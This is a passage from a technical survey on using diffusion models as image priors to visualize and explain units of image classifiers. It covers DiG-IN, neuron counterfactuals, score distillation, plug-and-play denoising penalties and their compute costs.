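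The encodings have no comparable constraint. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each holds 77 by 768 numbers, so the 50 copies contain about 3 million, roughly 180 times as many as the noise. The search can give them values that no written prompt would produce. Small steps and few updates keep the encodings close to that of the starting prompt, which protects image quality but also gives that prompt a lot of influence.

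### Four neurons that respond to water

To visualize neurons in the last layer of an SE-ResNet, Augustin and colleagues chose the starting prompt automatically. For each neuron, a vision-language model listed the objects in the five training photographs that activated the neuron most. Stable Diffusion then made eight images of each object, and the object whose images activated the neuron most became the starting prompt.

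For several neurons, the best object was "water", but ordinary generated pictures of water excited them only weakly. After optimization, the images for four of these neurons showed four different kinds of water. Each neuron responded strongly to its own images and weakly to those made for the other three. The method found similar distinctions among neurons for leaves and among neurons for reddish sand, where one responded more strongly to piles and another to larger chunks.

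This cross-check is more useful than attractive pictures alone because, if the images merely showed what Stable Diffusion draws for "water", all four neurons should have responded about equally to all of them. The check doesn't rule out faint patterns specific to each neuron, but photographs of the four kinds of water would test that possibility.

The optimized images activated the neurons more strongly than any training photograph did. An adversarial pattern could cause this, but so could averaging. A last-layer neuron in this type of network typically averages over positions, so an image filled with one texture can activate it more than any photograph that also contains a boat and a sky. In either case, the optimized images show what the neuron responds to most strongly but provide little information about what it responds to in everyday use.

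### Changing one neuron in a real photograph

Augustin and colleagues also introduced neuron counterfactuals, which start from a photograph and raise or lower one neuron's activation while preserving the main object. They first find noise and empty-prompt encodings that reproduce the photograph. Then they maximize

$$s(x) - w\,\big\| M \odot (x-\hat x)\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is the photograph, $M$ is a mask covering the object, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $w$ is a weight. (The full objective has a second penalty of the same form on the latent.) To lower the activation, they reverse the sign of $s$.

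They applied this to neurons of a ResNet-50 that earlier researchers had labelled as spurious, meaning that they respond to the surroundings of a class instead of the object. Raising the activation of a neuron linked to "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. Changing a neuron linked to "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. These edits hardly altered the animals but greatly changed the network's confidence in the class. An older method that optimizes the pixels reached higher activations, but it did so mostly by adding artificial-looking patterns and often lowered the confidence in the class.

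To quantify this, they attributed each neuron's activation to image positions and measured how much came from outside the object. They did this for four neurons labeled "spurious" and four labeled "core", the label for neurons that respond to the object itself.

| Class | Neuron | Earlier label | Share of activation outside the object | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie chicken | 565 | Spurious | 0.82 | 6.45 |
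| Fiddler crab | 870 | Spurious | 0.86 | 3.14 |
| Great white shark | 1697 | Spurious | 0.77 | 5.22 |
| American alligator | 341 | Spurious | 0.83 | 5.76 |
| Prairie chicken | 1297 | Core | 0.44 | 5.29 |
| Fiddler crab | 952 | Core | 0.50 | 7.07 |
| Koala | 1571 | Core | 0.33 | 6.73 |
| Leonberg (a dog) | 1065 | Core | 0.31 | 5.86 |

The two groups' shares don't overlap, which supports the earlier labels. But the shares depend on the method. The penalty protects the object, so the search has to put most new content in the background, which raises the share even for core neurons. A small object also leaves more background to activate. The prairie chicken and fiddler crab rows are the fairest comparison because each class appears in both groups.

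In a further experiment, Augustin and colleagues maximized a direction in the network's features that earlier work had linked to "great white shark", starting from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator. The water's surface changed and the network predicted "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. This is good evidence that a certain look of water is enough for the prediction.

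### Images on which two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN can also maximize the difference between two classifiers' probabilities for a class, $p_f(y\mid x) - p_g(y\mid x)$. This objective is well suited to a strong image prior because both classifiers receive the same image, including whatever the prompt adds to it, so a large difference must come from the classifiers themselves.

In one comparison, $f$ was an adversarially trained vision transformer and $g$ an ordinary one. The images kept the objects' shapes but lost their texture and began to look like cartoons. When the roles were reversed, the objects gained texture and changed shape. This agrees with earlier findings that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape.

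Augustin and colleagues also looked for errors of a CLIP classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose written name fits best, by comparing it with a second classifier. Besides the errors on waffles and stone bridges mentioned earlier, they found that CLIP labels a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon" and the words "space bar" against a starry background as the key on a keyboard. They found real images with the same errors, although only a few for "space bar". Replacing the second classifier hardly changed the errors found, so the errors come from CLIP. The bridge error is also common in ordinary data, with CLIP labeling 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

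### The counterfactual user study

For class counterfactuals, DiG-IN reverses the mask so that the object can change while the background stays. Augustin and colleagues compared the results with those of the earlier method that uses a robust classifier's gradient. Thirty people rated images for up to 30 randomly chosen pairs of original and target class.

| Judgement | Earlier method | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
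| The image is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Mainly the object changed | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Preferred overall | 18.1% | 59.5% |

Raters considered the two equal in the remaining 22.5% of comparisons. The study excluded cases where either method failed to reach a confidence of 0.8, so it measures the quality of successful images, not how often each method succeeds.

The comparison also favours DiG-IN because its prompt replaces the original class name with the target's, which steers Stable Diffusion toward the target before the classifier has any influence. The earlier method used a diffusion model without class labels or prompts. Raters may therefore have rewarded what Stable Diffusion had learned about the target class rather than what the classifier had learned.

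Some examples suggest that the classifier still contributes. Changing only the prompt turned a walker hound into an image that the classifier scored 0.00 for "redbone", another hound, and optimization raised the score to 0.99. In some cases, optimizing from the same starting point with four different classifiers also produced visibly different images. The user study would have shown how much optimization adds if it had included images made by changing only the prompt.

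### Local optima, starting prompts and missing concepts

Augustin and colleagues describe the search as highly non-convex, meaning it has many local peaks and the result depends on the starting point. With 15 or 20 updates, the search often doesn't reach even the nearest peak.

Their automatic choice of prompt makes this dependence stronger, because it starts each neuron's search from an object in the photographs that excite that neuron most. If the neuron also responds to something else, the search is unlikely to reach it. Augustin and colleagues say that they show one concept per neuron and don't aim for a complete list. Fresh noise with the same prompt would vary the composition more than the concept. To look for further concepts, a researcher should use several unrelated prompts and compare the activations they reach. If a search that starts from "a photograph of a kitchen" still ends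 in water, that is much better evidence for a water neuron than a search that started from "water".

The generator can also lack the concept. Stable Diffusion doesn't associate "Clumber" with the spaniel of that name, so a counterfactual towards this breed began with a picture of a person. The optimization restored the background but never produced the dog. A failure like this looks the same as the result for a unit that has no clear preference. DOODL's bird and dog experiments show that the classifier's gradient can supply some missing detail, but they used new varieties of animals that Stable Diffusion could already draw. The generator's usual defects also appear in the visualizations, such as the badly formed hands and feet in one neuron's images.

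### What later noise optimizers change

D-Flow, by Ben-Hamu and colleagues, instead uses L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from past gradients, and a more accurate solver that needs only six denoiser evaluations. An image still took 5 to 15 minutes, and up to 40 with a large text-to-image model. They found that a penalty on the noise was often unnecessary, because the gradient through the sampler already tended to produce natural changes.

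D-Flow's experiments with molecules show the limits of that protection. The goal was to generate a molecule that a network predicted would have a given property. D-Flow came much closer to the requested values than models trained for the purpose, but only 56% to 61% of its molecules were chemically stable, compared with 72% of those the same generator made without optimization. Optimization may also make images less natural, which would be harder to detect than chemical instability.

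Tang and colleagues optimize both the starting noise and the fresh noise that a stochastic sampler adds at every step. They adjust about 50 times as many numbers as when optimizing the starting noise alone, and the objective rose faster. With a network's rating of attractiveness as the objective, the mean score rose from 5.37 without optimization to 7.20 after three minutes. Drawing ordinary samples for ten minutes and keeping the best gave 6.53. Loss-guided diffusion, which averages over random guesses of the clean image, reached at most 5.34.

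The faster search also produces unnatural images sooner. When Tang and colleagues maximized brightness for the prompt "black duck", the duck was white after 50 updates. They therefore added a penalty that splits the noise into short pieces and checks whether the pieces have the mean and covariance expected of random noise. To make the check harder to evade, they averaged it over random rearrangements of the noise values. At equal brightness, images made with the penalty matched their prompts better than those made without it.

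This penalty is stricter than one on length alone, since it rejects a vector of identical values. But because it averages over all rearrangements, it depends only on which values occur, not where. Noise values sorted from smallest to largest across the image would be penalized no more than the same values in random order. Tang and colleagues also consider only searches that leave the generator's usual range, and set aside objectives that an almost unchanged image can satisfy. Such images are adversarial examples, so the penalty offers little protection against the faint patterns that mislead ordinary classifiers.

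*MIRA* (2025) extends the criticism by proving that two noise vectors can be close but produce dissimilar distributions of images. It directly penalizes departures in the distribution of images. This is closer to the definition of the tilted distribution, which also measures distance from the prior on images.

*ReNO*, by Eyring and colleagues, mainly reduces the time. It uses one-step models and up to 50 updates, and takes 20 to 50 seconds per image, compared with the 10 minutes they report for DOODL and 40 for D-Flow. When they maximized one colour channel and minimized the other two, the car in the picture changed colour first and the background followed, but the image didn't collapse into a uniform red or blue. They guard against over-optimization by combining four objectives, three from networks trained on human preferences and one from CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its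 prompt. This makes sense for producing better pictures but doesn't suit the study of a single unit, because the other networks would also shape the image.

In *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) kept the noise fixed and optimized only the conditioning. They report that this worked better than optimizing the noise when designing laser pulses and schedules for data centres. The conditioning enters at every sampling step, so its gradient has short paths through the sampler as well as long ones. They repeat the search from several noise draws to cover different kinds of solution.

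DiG-IN makes nearly the same choice by using a tiny step size for the noise. For visualization, however, the evidence on optimizing the conditioning alone is less encouraging. DiffExplainer, which optimizes a prompt encoding for Stable Diffusion, produced the least clear images on average in the human ratings of DINOv3 features. In the design problems, the conditioning was a few performance targets with a direct physical meaning, whereas a prompt encoding has tens of thousands of numbers, and many different encodings can produce the same activation.

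## Using the denoiser as a regularizer while the pixels are optimized

Optimizing a starting noise or a prompt encoding takes a full sampling run for every update. An alternative is to optimize the pixels directly, as the earliest activation maximization methods did, with the denoiser replacing hand-designed regularizers. The classifier then evaluates the current image rather than a blurred prediction, and its gradient does not have to pass through a chain of sampling steps. Each update needs only one call to the denoiser, which gives a direction towards more natural images.

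The denoiser can correct the image after every gradient step, or the objective can include the denoiser's error as a penalty. With a suitable weight, both methods push the image in the same direction.

### Why a denoising step climbs the log-density

Let $u = x + \sigma n$ be a clean image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p_\sigma$ be the density of $u$. The noisy image $x_t$ has this form after division by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, with $\sigma^2 = (1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$. The formula for the score function derived earlier then becomes

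$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(u) = \frac{\mathbb E[x\mid u]-u}{\sigma^2}.$$

A perfect denoiser returns $D_\sigma(u)=\mathbb E[x\mid u]$. Its correction $D_\sigma(u)-u$ is therefore $\sigma^2$ times the score function. This justifies alternating two steps,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla s(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \gamma\,\big(D_\sigma(x)-x\big),$$

with a step size $\eta$ and a fraction $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For small steps, the image stops changing at a peak of $\log p_\sigma(x)+\beta s(x)$, where $\beta = \eta/(\gamma\sigma^2)$. The noise level therefore helps set the balance between activation and naturalness. Lowering $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 with the same step sizes raises $\beta$ a hundredfold.

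The denoiser was trained on noisy images, but a half-finished visualization doesn't contain Gaussian noise at the stated level. The identity holds for every $u$, but the network estimates it well only for inputs like its training images. Adding fresh noise before each denoising step makes the input resemble those images.

Image restoration uses the same alternation, called plug-and-play priors, but the first step fits the image to a blurred or incomplete measurement. *Principled Probabilistic Imaging using Diffusion Models as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024) credits the framework with convergence guarantees and strong results. The guarantees don't necessarily hold for visualization, because such proofs need assumptions about the measurement term or the denoiser, and a class logit is neither concave nor bounded.

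### From blurring to Plug and Play Generative Networks

Early feature visualization already contained a crude version of this method. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of regularizers applies an operator $r$, such as a slight Gaussian blur, at every step:

$$x_{k+1} = r(x_k) + \eta\,\nabla s(x_k).$$

A blur is a reasonable denoiser if images are Gaussian. In that case, the best denoiser multiplies the image's component along each direction by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the variance in that direction. In the earlier example, a smooth change of shape had variance 1 and a fine checkerboard had variance 0.0001. At $\sigma=0.1$, this denoiser keeps 99% of the shape change and 1% of the checkerboard. But a blur applies the same filter everywhere, so it also softens the outline of the object.

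In 2017, Nguyen, Clune and three co-authors replaced the fixed filter with a learned one in Plug and Play Generative Networks. Their search variable was a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers, which a generator network $G$ turned into an image. They trained a denoising autoencoder $R$, a network that recovers a code from a noisy copy of it. By the identity above, $R(h)-h$ points along the gradient of the log-density of codes, which gives the update

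$$h \leftarrow h + \epsilon_1 \nabla_h \log p\big(y\mid G(h)\big) + \epsilon_2\,\big(R(h)-h\big) + \epsilon_3\,\xi .$$

The last term is fresh Gaussian noise. An earlier version of the method used a hand-designed prior that clipped the code and penalized its squared length. The images from that version resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the learned prior produced more varied images.

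Work on the earlier version offers some evidence that a learned prior need not hide a network's peculiarities. The researchers trained CaffeNet on photographs with permuted colour channels, and the visualizations reproduced the wrong colours. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network gave it that caption too. For a hidden unit that seemed to detect television screens, the synthesized images suggested that it also detected people on television.

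Neuroscientists later used the Plug and Play prior to make images for neurons in live macaques. For neurons known to be tuned to faces, the images showed eyes.

The generator had been trained to invert a late layer of CaffeNet, and according to the survey, a prior can favour one network over others in a comparison. A diffusion denoiser avoids that particular dependence because it is trained only on images. It also covers a range of noise levels, so it can correct the layout at high noise and the texture at low noise.

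### The denoising error as a penalty

Graikos, Jojic and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion models as plug-and-play priors*, kept the denoiser's training loss but made the image the variable. In the notation used here, they minimize

$$F(x) = \sum_t \mathbb E_\epsilon\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 - \beta s(x),$$

where $x_t$ is the image $x$ noised to level $t$ with the noise $\epsilon$.

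They derive this by looking for the distribution $q$ closest to the tilted distribution and then restricting $q$ to a single image. The algorithm is short:

1. Start from an image of Gaussian noise.
2. Take the next noise level from a falling schedule, draw $\epsilon$ and form $x_t$.
3. Run the denoiser and compute its squared error.
4. Move $x$ down the gradient of that error minus $\beta s(x)$, then return to step 2.

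Optimizing the image at all noise levels together made it hard to steer towards a good solution, so the optimization went from high noise levels to low ones. For handwritten digits, the schedule also oscillated, which let the search revise the coarse structure after some details had appeared.

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, tried the same loss while building three-dimensional objects from text. It failed to produce realistic pictures even when they optimized bare pixels, and they found the objective brittle and its schedules hard to tune. They then examined its gradient, which up to a constant is

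$$\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\!\left[w(t)\left(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\!\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big)\right].$$

Leaving out the denoiser's Jacobian gives score distillation sampling:

$$g = \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big)\Big].$$

To visualize a unit, one would move the image along $\beta\nabla s(x)-g$. The denoiser then needs only a forward pass.

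RED-diff, an image-restoration method that Mardani and colleagues proposed in 2023, arrives at the same kind of push by fitting a very narrow Gaussian to the distribution of possible restorations. With the measurement term replaced by the classifier objective, its loss becomes

$$-\beta s(x) + \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\lambda_t\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big)^{\!\top}x\Big], \qquad \lambda_t \propto \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

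where the difference in brackets counts as a constant during differentiation. The weight has a simple meaning. Substituting $x_t$ into the formula for the predicted clean image gives

$$x-\hat x_0(x_t) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big),$$

so RED-diff moves the image towards its own denoised version. That is the alternation from the start of this section, with fresh noise added before each denoising step.

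### What dropping the Jacobian changes

Dropping the Jacobian changes the objective from minimizing a prediction error to increasing a smoothed log-density. The noise $\epsilon$ averages to zero, so the average gradient depends only on $\mathbb E[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)]$, which is proportional to the negative score function averaged over noised copies of $x$. Poole and colleagues prove that this average gradient is the gradient of a weighted Kullback-Leibler divergence between those noised copies and the diffusion model's noisy images.

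They give two reasons for leaving the Jacobian out. Backpropagating through the denoiser is expensive, and the Jacobian is badly conditioned at low noise. The shape and checkerboard example shows how badly. For a direction of variance $v$, a perfect denoiser's Jacobian is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\bar\alpha_t v+1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

At $\bar\alpha_t=0.9999$ this value is 0.01 for the shape and 50 for the checkerboard. Even without the Jacobian, the push is 5,000 times stronger for a change in the checkerboard than for an equal change in the shape, and multiplying by the Jacobian raises that ratio to 25 million. A step size small enough for the checkerboard would then leave the shape practically unchanged.

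### How the weights divide the work between noise levels

Poole and colleagues used $w(t)=1-\bar\alpha_t$ and found that a uniform weight worked about as well. They drew noise levels at random, excluding the lowest and highest 2% for numerical stability. RED-diff's weight grows much faster with the noise. The table gives both weights on the 1000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues. The last two columns show how much of an image change one full denoising correction ($\gamma=1$) removes on average, assuming a Gaussian prior and a perfect denoiser.

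| Noise step | DreamFusion weight | RED-diff weight | Shape removed | Checkerboard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 34% | over 99% |
| 500 | 0.92 | 3.4 | 92% | over 99% |
| 1000 | 1.00 | 157 | over 99% | over 99% |

The denoiser's correction removes the checkerboard pattern while keeping the shape only at low noise levels. At high levels it removes both and replaces them with content that is average for the diffusion model. It therefore makes sense to lower the noise level during optimization, since ending at a high level would erase the shape already formed.

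The table also shows a danger for visualization: a penalty concentrated on middle and high noise penalizes adversarial directions far less than the tilted distribution does. In this example, the log-density of clean images penalizes the checkerboard 10,000 times as strongly as an equally large change of shape. The score distillation push against the checkerboard is only about three times as strong as the push against the change of shape at noise step 200, and the two are almost equal at step 500. The classifier's gradient also reaches the pixels without passing through the denoiser, whereas in plug-in guidance it does pass through, and the denoiser filters out some of the adversarial patterns.

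When the schedule falls, the classifier weight must fall too. Between steps 500 and 10, the denoiser's correction to the shape weakens by a factor of nearly 500. If the classifier's push stays constant, it dominates at the end and drives the image towards extreme activations. Graikos and colleagues likewise had to reduce the weight of the added objective from 0.01 to zero during the search to get good samples of handwritten digits.

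### Why the penalty prefers an almost empty image

Suppose an "image" of 256 by 256 pixels with three colours consists of 196,608 independent standard normal values. A perfect denoiser predicts $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;x_t$, and its expected squared error on noised copies of $x$ is

$$\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\|x\|^2 + 196{,}608\;\bar\alpha_t^2 .$$

The penalty is smallest at $\|x\|=0$, which is a flat grey image. A typical sample has length $\sqrt{196{,}608}\approx 443$. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the expected error is about 98,300 for that sample and 49,200 for the grey image, so the grey image's penalty is half as large. The update without the Jacobian is proportional to $x$ and also drives $x$ to zero.

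Zhou and colleagues bound how often samples come near that peak. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, a vector of $d$ standard normal values has length below $a\sqrt d$ with probability at most $\exp(-(1-a^2)^2d/4)$. At this image size, $\sqrt d$ is about 443, and fewer than four samples in a billion are more than 1% shorter than that.

When a linear objective $s(x)=c^\top x$ with $\|c\|=1$ is added and the exact log-density replaces the denoising error, the best image is $\beta c$. For $\beta=6$, its activation and length are both 6. Samples from the tilted distribution also have an average activation of 6, but their length is still about 443, because the components orthogonal to $c$ vary as usual.

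The optimized image contains only the unit's preferred pattern, which could be convenient for a visualization because there is no irrelevant background to misread. But every search ends at the same image, so the searches can't show what else an image could contain while still activating the unit. With real photographs, setting everything else to its most probable value also tends to produce smooth surfaces where a photograph would have texture.

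Poole and colleagues report that, compared with ordinary sampling, score distillation often gave oversmoothed and oversaturated images with little variety, and that their three-dimensional objects hardly differed between random starts. They suggest that this may be inherent in the divergence they minimize, which favors a single peak of the distribution.

The Gaussian example explains the smoothness and repetition, but a high guidance weight also contributes to the oversaturation. DreamFusion raised the classifier-free guidance weight to 100, far above what samplers normally use, to counter the smoothing. Suppose one colour value has mean 0 and variance 1 over all images, and mean $m$ and variance 0.5 over images that fit the prompt. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the push vanishes at $m$ without guidance, at $3.0m$ with a weight of 7.5, and at $3.9m$ with a weight of 100. Colour values this extreme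 soon reach the limit of the pixel range. Rescaling extreme values in the predicted clean image, a known remedy, helped partly for pictures but not for DreamFusion's three-dimensional objects.

Unit visualizations made with an unconditional diffusion model don't use this guidance, so their colours may be less extreme. With a text-to-image model and a prompt, strong colours could come from the guidance weight rather than the unit.

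### Random noise in the push

Every update uses a random $\epsilon$, so the push varies even when the image doesn't. In the standard Gaussian example, the push without its weight is

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\;x-\bar\alpha_t\,\epsilon .$$

For the image of length 6 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the useful part has length 3 and the random part has length 222. Averaging about 5,500 draws would make the two lengths equal. A small step size has a similar effect, because the random parts of successive updates partly cancel.

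Subtracting $\epsilon$ works much better for natural images. Along a direction in which they barely vary, a good denoiser identifies the added noise almost perfectly, so the subtraction removes it. For the checkerboard at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, only a ten-thousandth of the random part remains. The formula therefore keeps $\epsilon$ even though it averages to zero, and Poole and colleagues describe the result as a low-variance update. Drawing the noise level at random adds more variation, which a fixed decreasing schedule avoids.

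### Balancing the classifier against the penalty

The classifier gradient and the denoising gradient have unrelated units. Graikos and colleagues couldn't find a fixed weight that worked well for faces, so they limited the length of the classifier gradient to at most half that of the denoising gradient.

Under this rule, exact classifier and denoising gradients could cancel only if they were equally long, so the image could come to rest only where the denoising gradient was zero. The classifier would select one of the prior's peaks but could not move the image away from it. In practice, the denoising gradient contains random noise and never becomes zero, so the classifier can still shift the result. The size of this shift depends partly on how noisy the gradient is, which makes the rule a poor basis for comparing units.

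The earlier objective with a target activation, $-(s(x)-m)^2/2$, is easier to interpret. One can also raise $\beta$ while the activation is below $m$ and lower $\beta$ while it is above. With either approach, two units or two methods can produce images at the same activation, but the search can still reach $m$ through faint patterns.

### Two tests with ordinary classifiers

For faces, Graikos and colleagues combined an unconditional diffusion model with a separately trained ResNet-18 that recognizes attributes such as blond hair or a smile. They took 200 optimization steps while lowering the noise level from diffusion step 1000 to 200. The images acquired the requested attributes, coarse features first, but contained visible noise, which the researchers attributed to optimizing the classifier objective. The weak penalty on fine patterns at middle and high noise levels probably contributed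 too, since the schedule stopped before the lower levels that penalize those patterns most effectively.

Running the diffusion model alone from step 200 removed the noise. At that step the noising formula weights the image by 0.81 and the added noise by 0.58, so the final picture can differ considerably from the one the classifier scored highly. In some cases this wasn't enough to repair the image, while starting from a higher step risked erasing the attribute. The published evidence consists of example pictures, without the classifier's scores before and after the repair.

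The failures are particularly informative about the classifier. A request for eyeglasses produced the outlines of a frame drawn on the face, which the diffusion model didn't turn into glasses. A request for wavy hair produced curves that might satisfy the classifier, and a request for a smile with a moustache produced a comically drawn moustache. These images suggest which marks the classifier uses as evidence, which a stronger prior might have hidden. A request for both blond and black hair produced a picture that seemed to mix the two, yet the classifier labeled the person as only blond.

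ImageNet was much harder than faces. *Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models* (Go, Lee et al., 2022) applied the published code to an unconditional ImageNet diffusion model and an ordinary ResNet-50, using random target classes and the settings from the face experiments. The images were unrealistic, and more optimization steps made no significant difference. The images had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 358, compared with 29 for images that the same diffusion model generated without guidance using a 250-step sampler.

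The generated images had an Inception Score of 1.55, against 40.3 for the unguided images. This score is the exponential of the average information that an image provides about its class, as judged by a separate classifier, so its minimum is 1. The generated images provided 0.44 nats on average, and the unguided ones 3.7.

Go and colleagues also tried plug-in guidance with the same classifier. It hardly changed either score, so it failed to steer the images but left them looking natural. The penalty method also failed to steer the images, and it made them look less natural. Since both methods used the same two networks, the problem must be the optimization or its settings. Those settings came from work on faces, and ImageNet contains far more kinds of image, so a schedule tuned for ImageNet might do better. But Poole and colleagues had the same trouble when they used the plain denoising error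 with a different model and no classifier.

Both tests kept the Jacobian. None of the experiments covered here combines score distillation with an ordinary classifier, and none applies a diffusion penalty to a hidden neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. The same gap exists for model inversion, which reconstructs typical training images from a classifier. The expectation that these uses would produce smooth, saturated images with little variety comes from text-to-3D generation, and RED-diff's weighting comes from image restoration. Restoration is easier because a measurement determines much of the image, while a unit's activation provides only one number to match.

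### Latent models and other ways of making the image

With a latent diffusion model, the optimization can change the pixels and encode them for the denoiser, or change the latent and decode it for the classifier. If it changes the pixels, a pattern that the encoder ignores can excite the unit without raising the penalty. Changing the latent prevents this but requires a backward pass through the decoder. *Text-driven Visual Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Prior* (2023) points out that several latent versions of score distillation never use the decoder, which can worsen the results, and adds two losses that do. When the classifier takes decoded images, the optimization already uses the decoder.

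Score distillation also works when the variable being optimized is not an image. In *DreamFusion*, Poole and colleagues optimized a three-dimensional object and rendered it from random viewpoints. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest searching over a scene's lighting, geometry or appearance for visualization, so that a researcher can vary one factor at a time. *DreamFusion* sometimes renders the object in plain white, which prevents the search from painting a picture of a squirrel, for example, onto a flat surface. Rendering an optimized object this way would test whether a unit responds to the object's form or only to its surface colours.

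### Restoring the missing variety

Adding random noise to the updates seems the simplest remedy, but its effect depends on the amount. In the standard Gaussian example, if every update shrinks the image by 1% and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each value, the image's length settles near 31. Reaching 443, the length of a typical sample, requires noise of 0.14, and the procedure then draws samples instead of looking for a peak. Zhou and colleagues prove for Gaussian distributions in general that an optimizer that ends near the peak misses practically all typical samples unless its random error is comparable to their length.

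Graikos and colleagues also derive a version that replaces the single image with a Gaussian distribution of fixed width centered on it. The classifier then evaluates noisy copies of the image, which smooths its gradient, but a network trained on clean photographs may misclassify them. The copies differ only by independent noise in each pixel, so they don't represent different poses or backgrounds.

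Their final unguided denoising also restores some natural variation. Applying it to the Gaussian image $\beta c$ from step 200 would raise the length to about 334 and keep 66% of the activation. Starting from step 400 would raise the length to 435 but keep only about 20% of the activation, which is the same trade-off they met with the faces.

Variational score distillation, from *ProlificDreamer* (2023), changes what the optimization is looking for. It optimizes a population of images and trains a second denoiser $\epsilon_\phi$ on noised copies of that population. The second denoiser's prediction replaces the random noise in the push:

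$$g = \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t)\big)\Big].$$

The push is zero when the two denoisers agree, which happens when the population matches the distribution of the diffusion model's images. If the images in the population are too similar, the difference between the denoisers' predictions pushes them apart. In the Gaussian example, this continues until each value has variance 1 and the images have length 443. With a single image and a perfectly trained second denoiser, $\epsilon_\phi$ recovers $\epsilon$ exactly and the method reduces to ordinary score distillation.

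Adding $\beta\nabla s$ to every member's update would bring the population close to the tilted distribution. The match isn't exact because the method compares distributions after adding noise, which changes the balance between activation and naturalness. For the linear objective and Gaussian prior, this only rescales $\beta$.

The second denoiser has to keep training as the population changes, and every new unit needs its own training run. That is feasible for a few classes but takes a lot of compute for a dictionary of thousands of features. The method also doesn't change the classifier's gradient, so a varied population could still share the same faint adversarial pattern.

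## Compute, memory and fair comparison

Every coupling except variational score distillation uses only existing networks, so counting how often each one runs the denoiser and the classifier gives a first estimate of the compute it needs.

### Counting the passes

Let $T$ be the number of sampling steps, $k$ the number of times universal guidance runs each step, $m$ the number of inner gradient steps it takes on the predicted clean image, and $K$ the number of optimization rounds. A classifier gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. Let $A_d$ be the memory needed to store the intermediate values for one backward pass through the denoiser, and $A_c$ the same for the classifier and, if there is one, the decoder.

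| Coupling | Denoiser forward passes | Denoiser backward passes | Classifier gradients | Peak memory for stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in guidance | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ | $A_d + A_c$ |
| Plug-in guidance by direct injection | $T$ | 0 | $T$ | $A_c$ |
| Universal guidance | $kT$ | $kT$ | $kT(1+m)$ | $A_d + A_c$ |
| Latent optimization with checkpointing | $(2K+1)T$ | $KT$ | $K$ | $\max(A_d, A_c)$, plus $T$ latents |
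| Score distillation | $K$ | 0 | $K$ | $A_c$ |
| Denoising error with its Jacobian | $K$ | $K$ | $K$ | $\max(A_d, A_c)$ |

Every row also needs room for the weights of both networks. The first two rows differ because direct injection skips the denoiser's Jacobian.

Universal guidance takes much longer than plug-in guidance but needs no more memory, because its repetitions run one after another. *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) counts $mkT$ denoiser steps for universal guidance, which is too many because the inner steps in Bansal and colleagues' algorithm run only the classifier.

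For latent optimization, checkpointing adds a second forward pass through every step. The extra $T$ comes from the final run, which shows the result of the last update. The classifier's stored values are freed before the denoiser's backward pass begins, so the two networks' stored values are never in memory together. Peak memory can therefore be lower than for plug-in guidance.

Classifier-free guidance doubles both denoiser columns, and averaging over crops multiplies the classifier column by the number of crops.

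### The count with published settings

To compare two classifiers, Augustin and colleagues used 15 rounds of 25 steps, with two denoiser calls per step. This required 1,550 forward calls (750 for the rounds, 750 for recomputation and 50 for the final image) and 750 backward passes.

For plug-in guidance, EnergyDPS follows the settings of DPS. *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives the official DPS setup as a 1,000-step DDPM run. Bansal and colleagues used at most $k=10$, for segmentation maps, with $m=0$. Score distillation has no published setting for unit visualization, so the last row uses the 1,000 updates that Zhou and colleagues ran MACO for.

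| Run | Denoiser forward | Denoiser backward | Total denoiser passes | Classifier gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiG-IN, 15 rounds of 25 steps | 1,550 | 750 | 2,300 | 240 |
| Plug-in guidance, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Universal guidance, 1,000 steps, $k=10$ | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Score distillation, 1,000 updates | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

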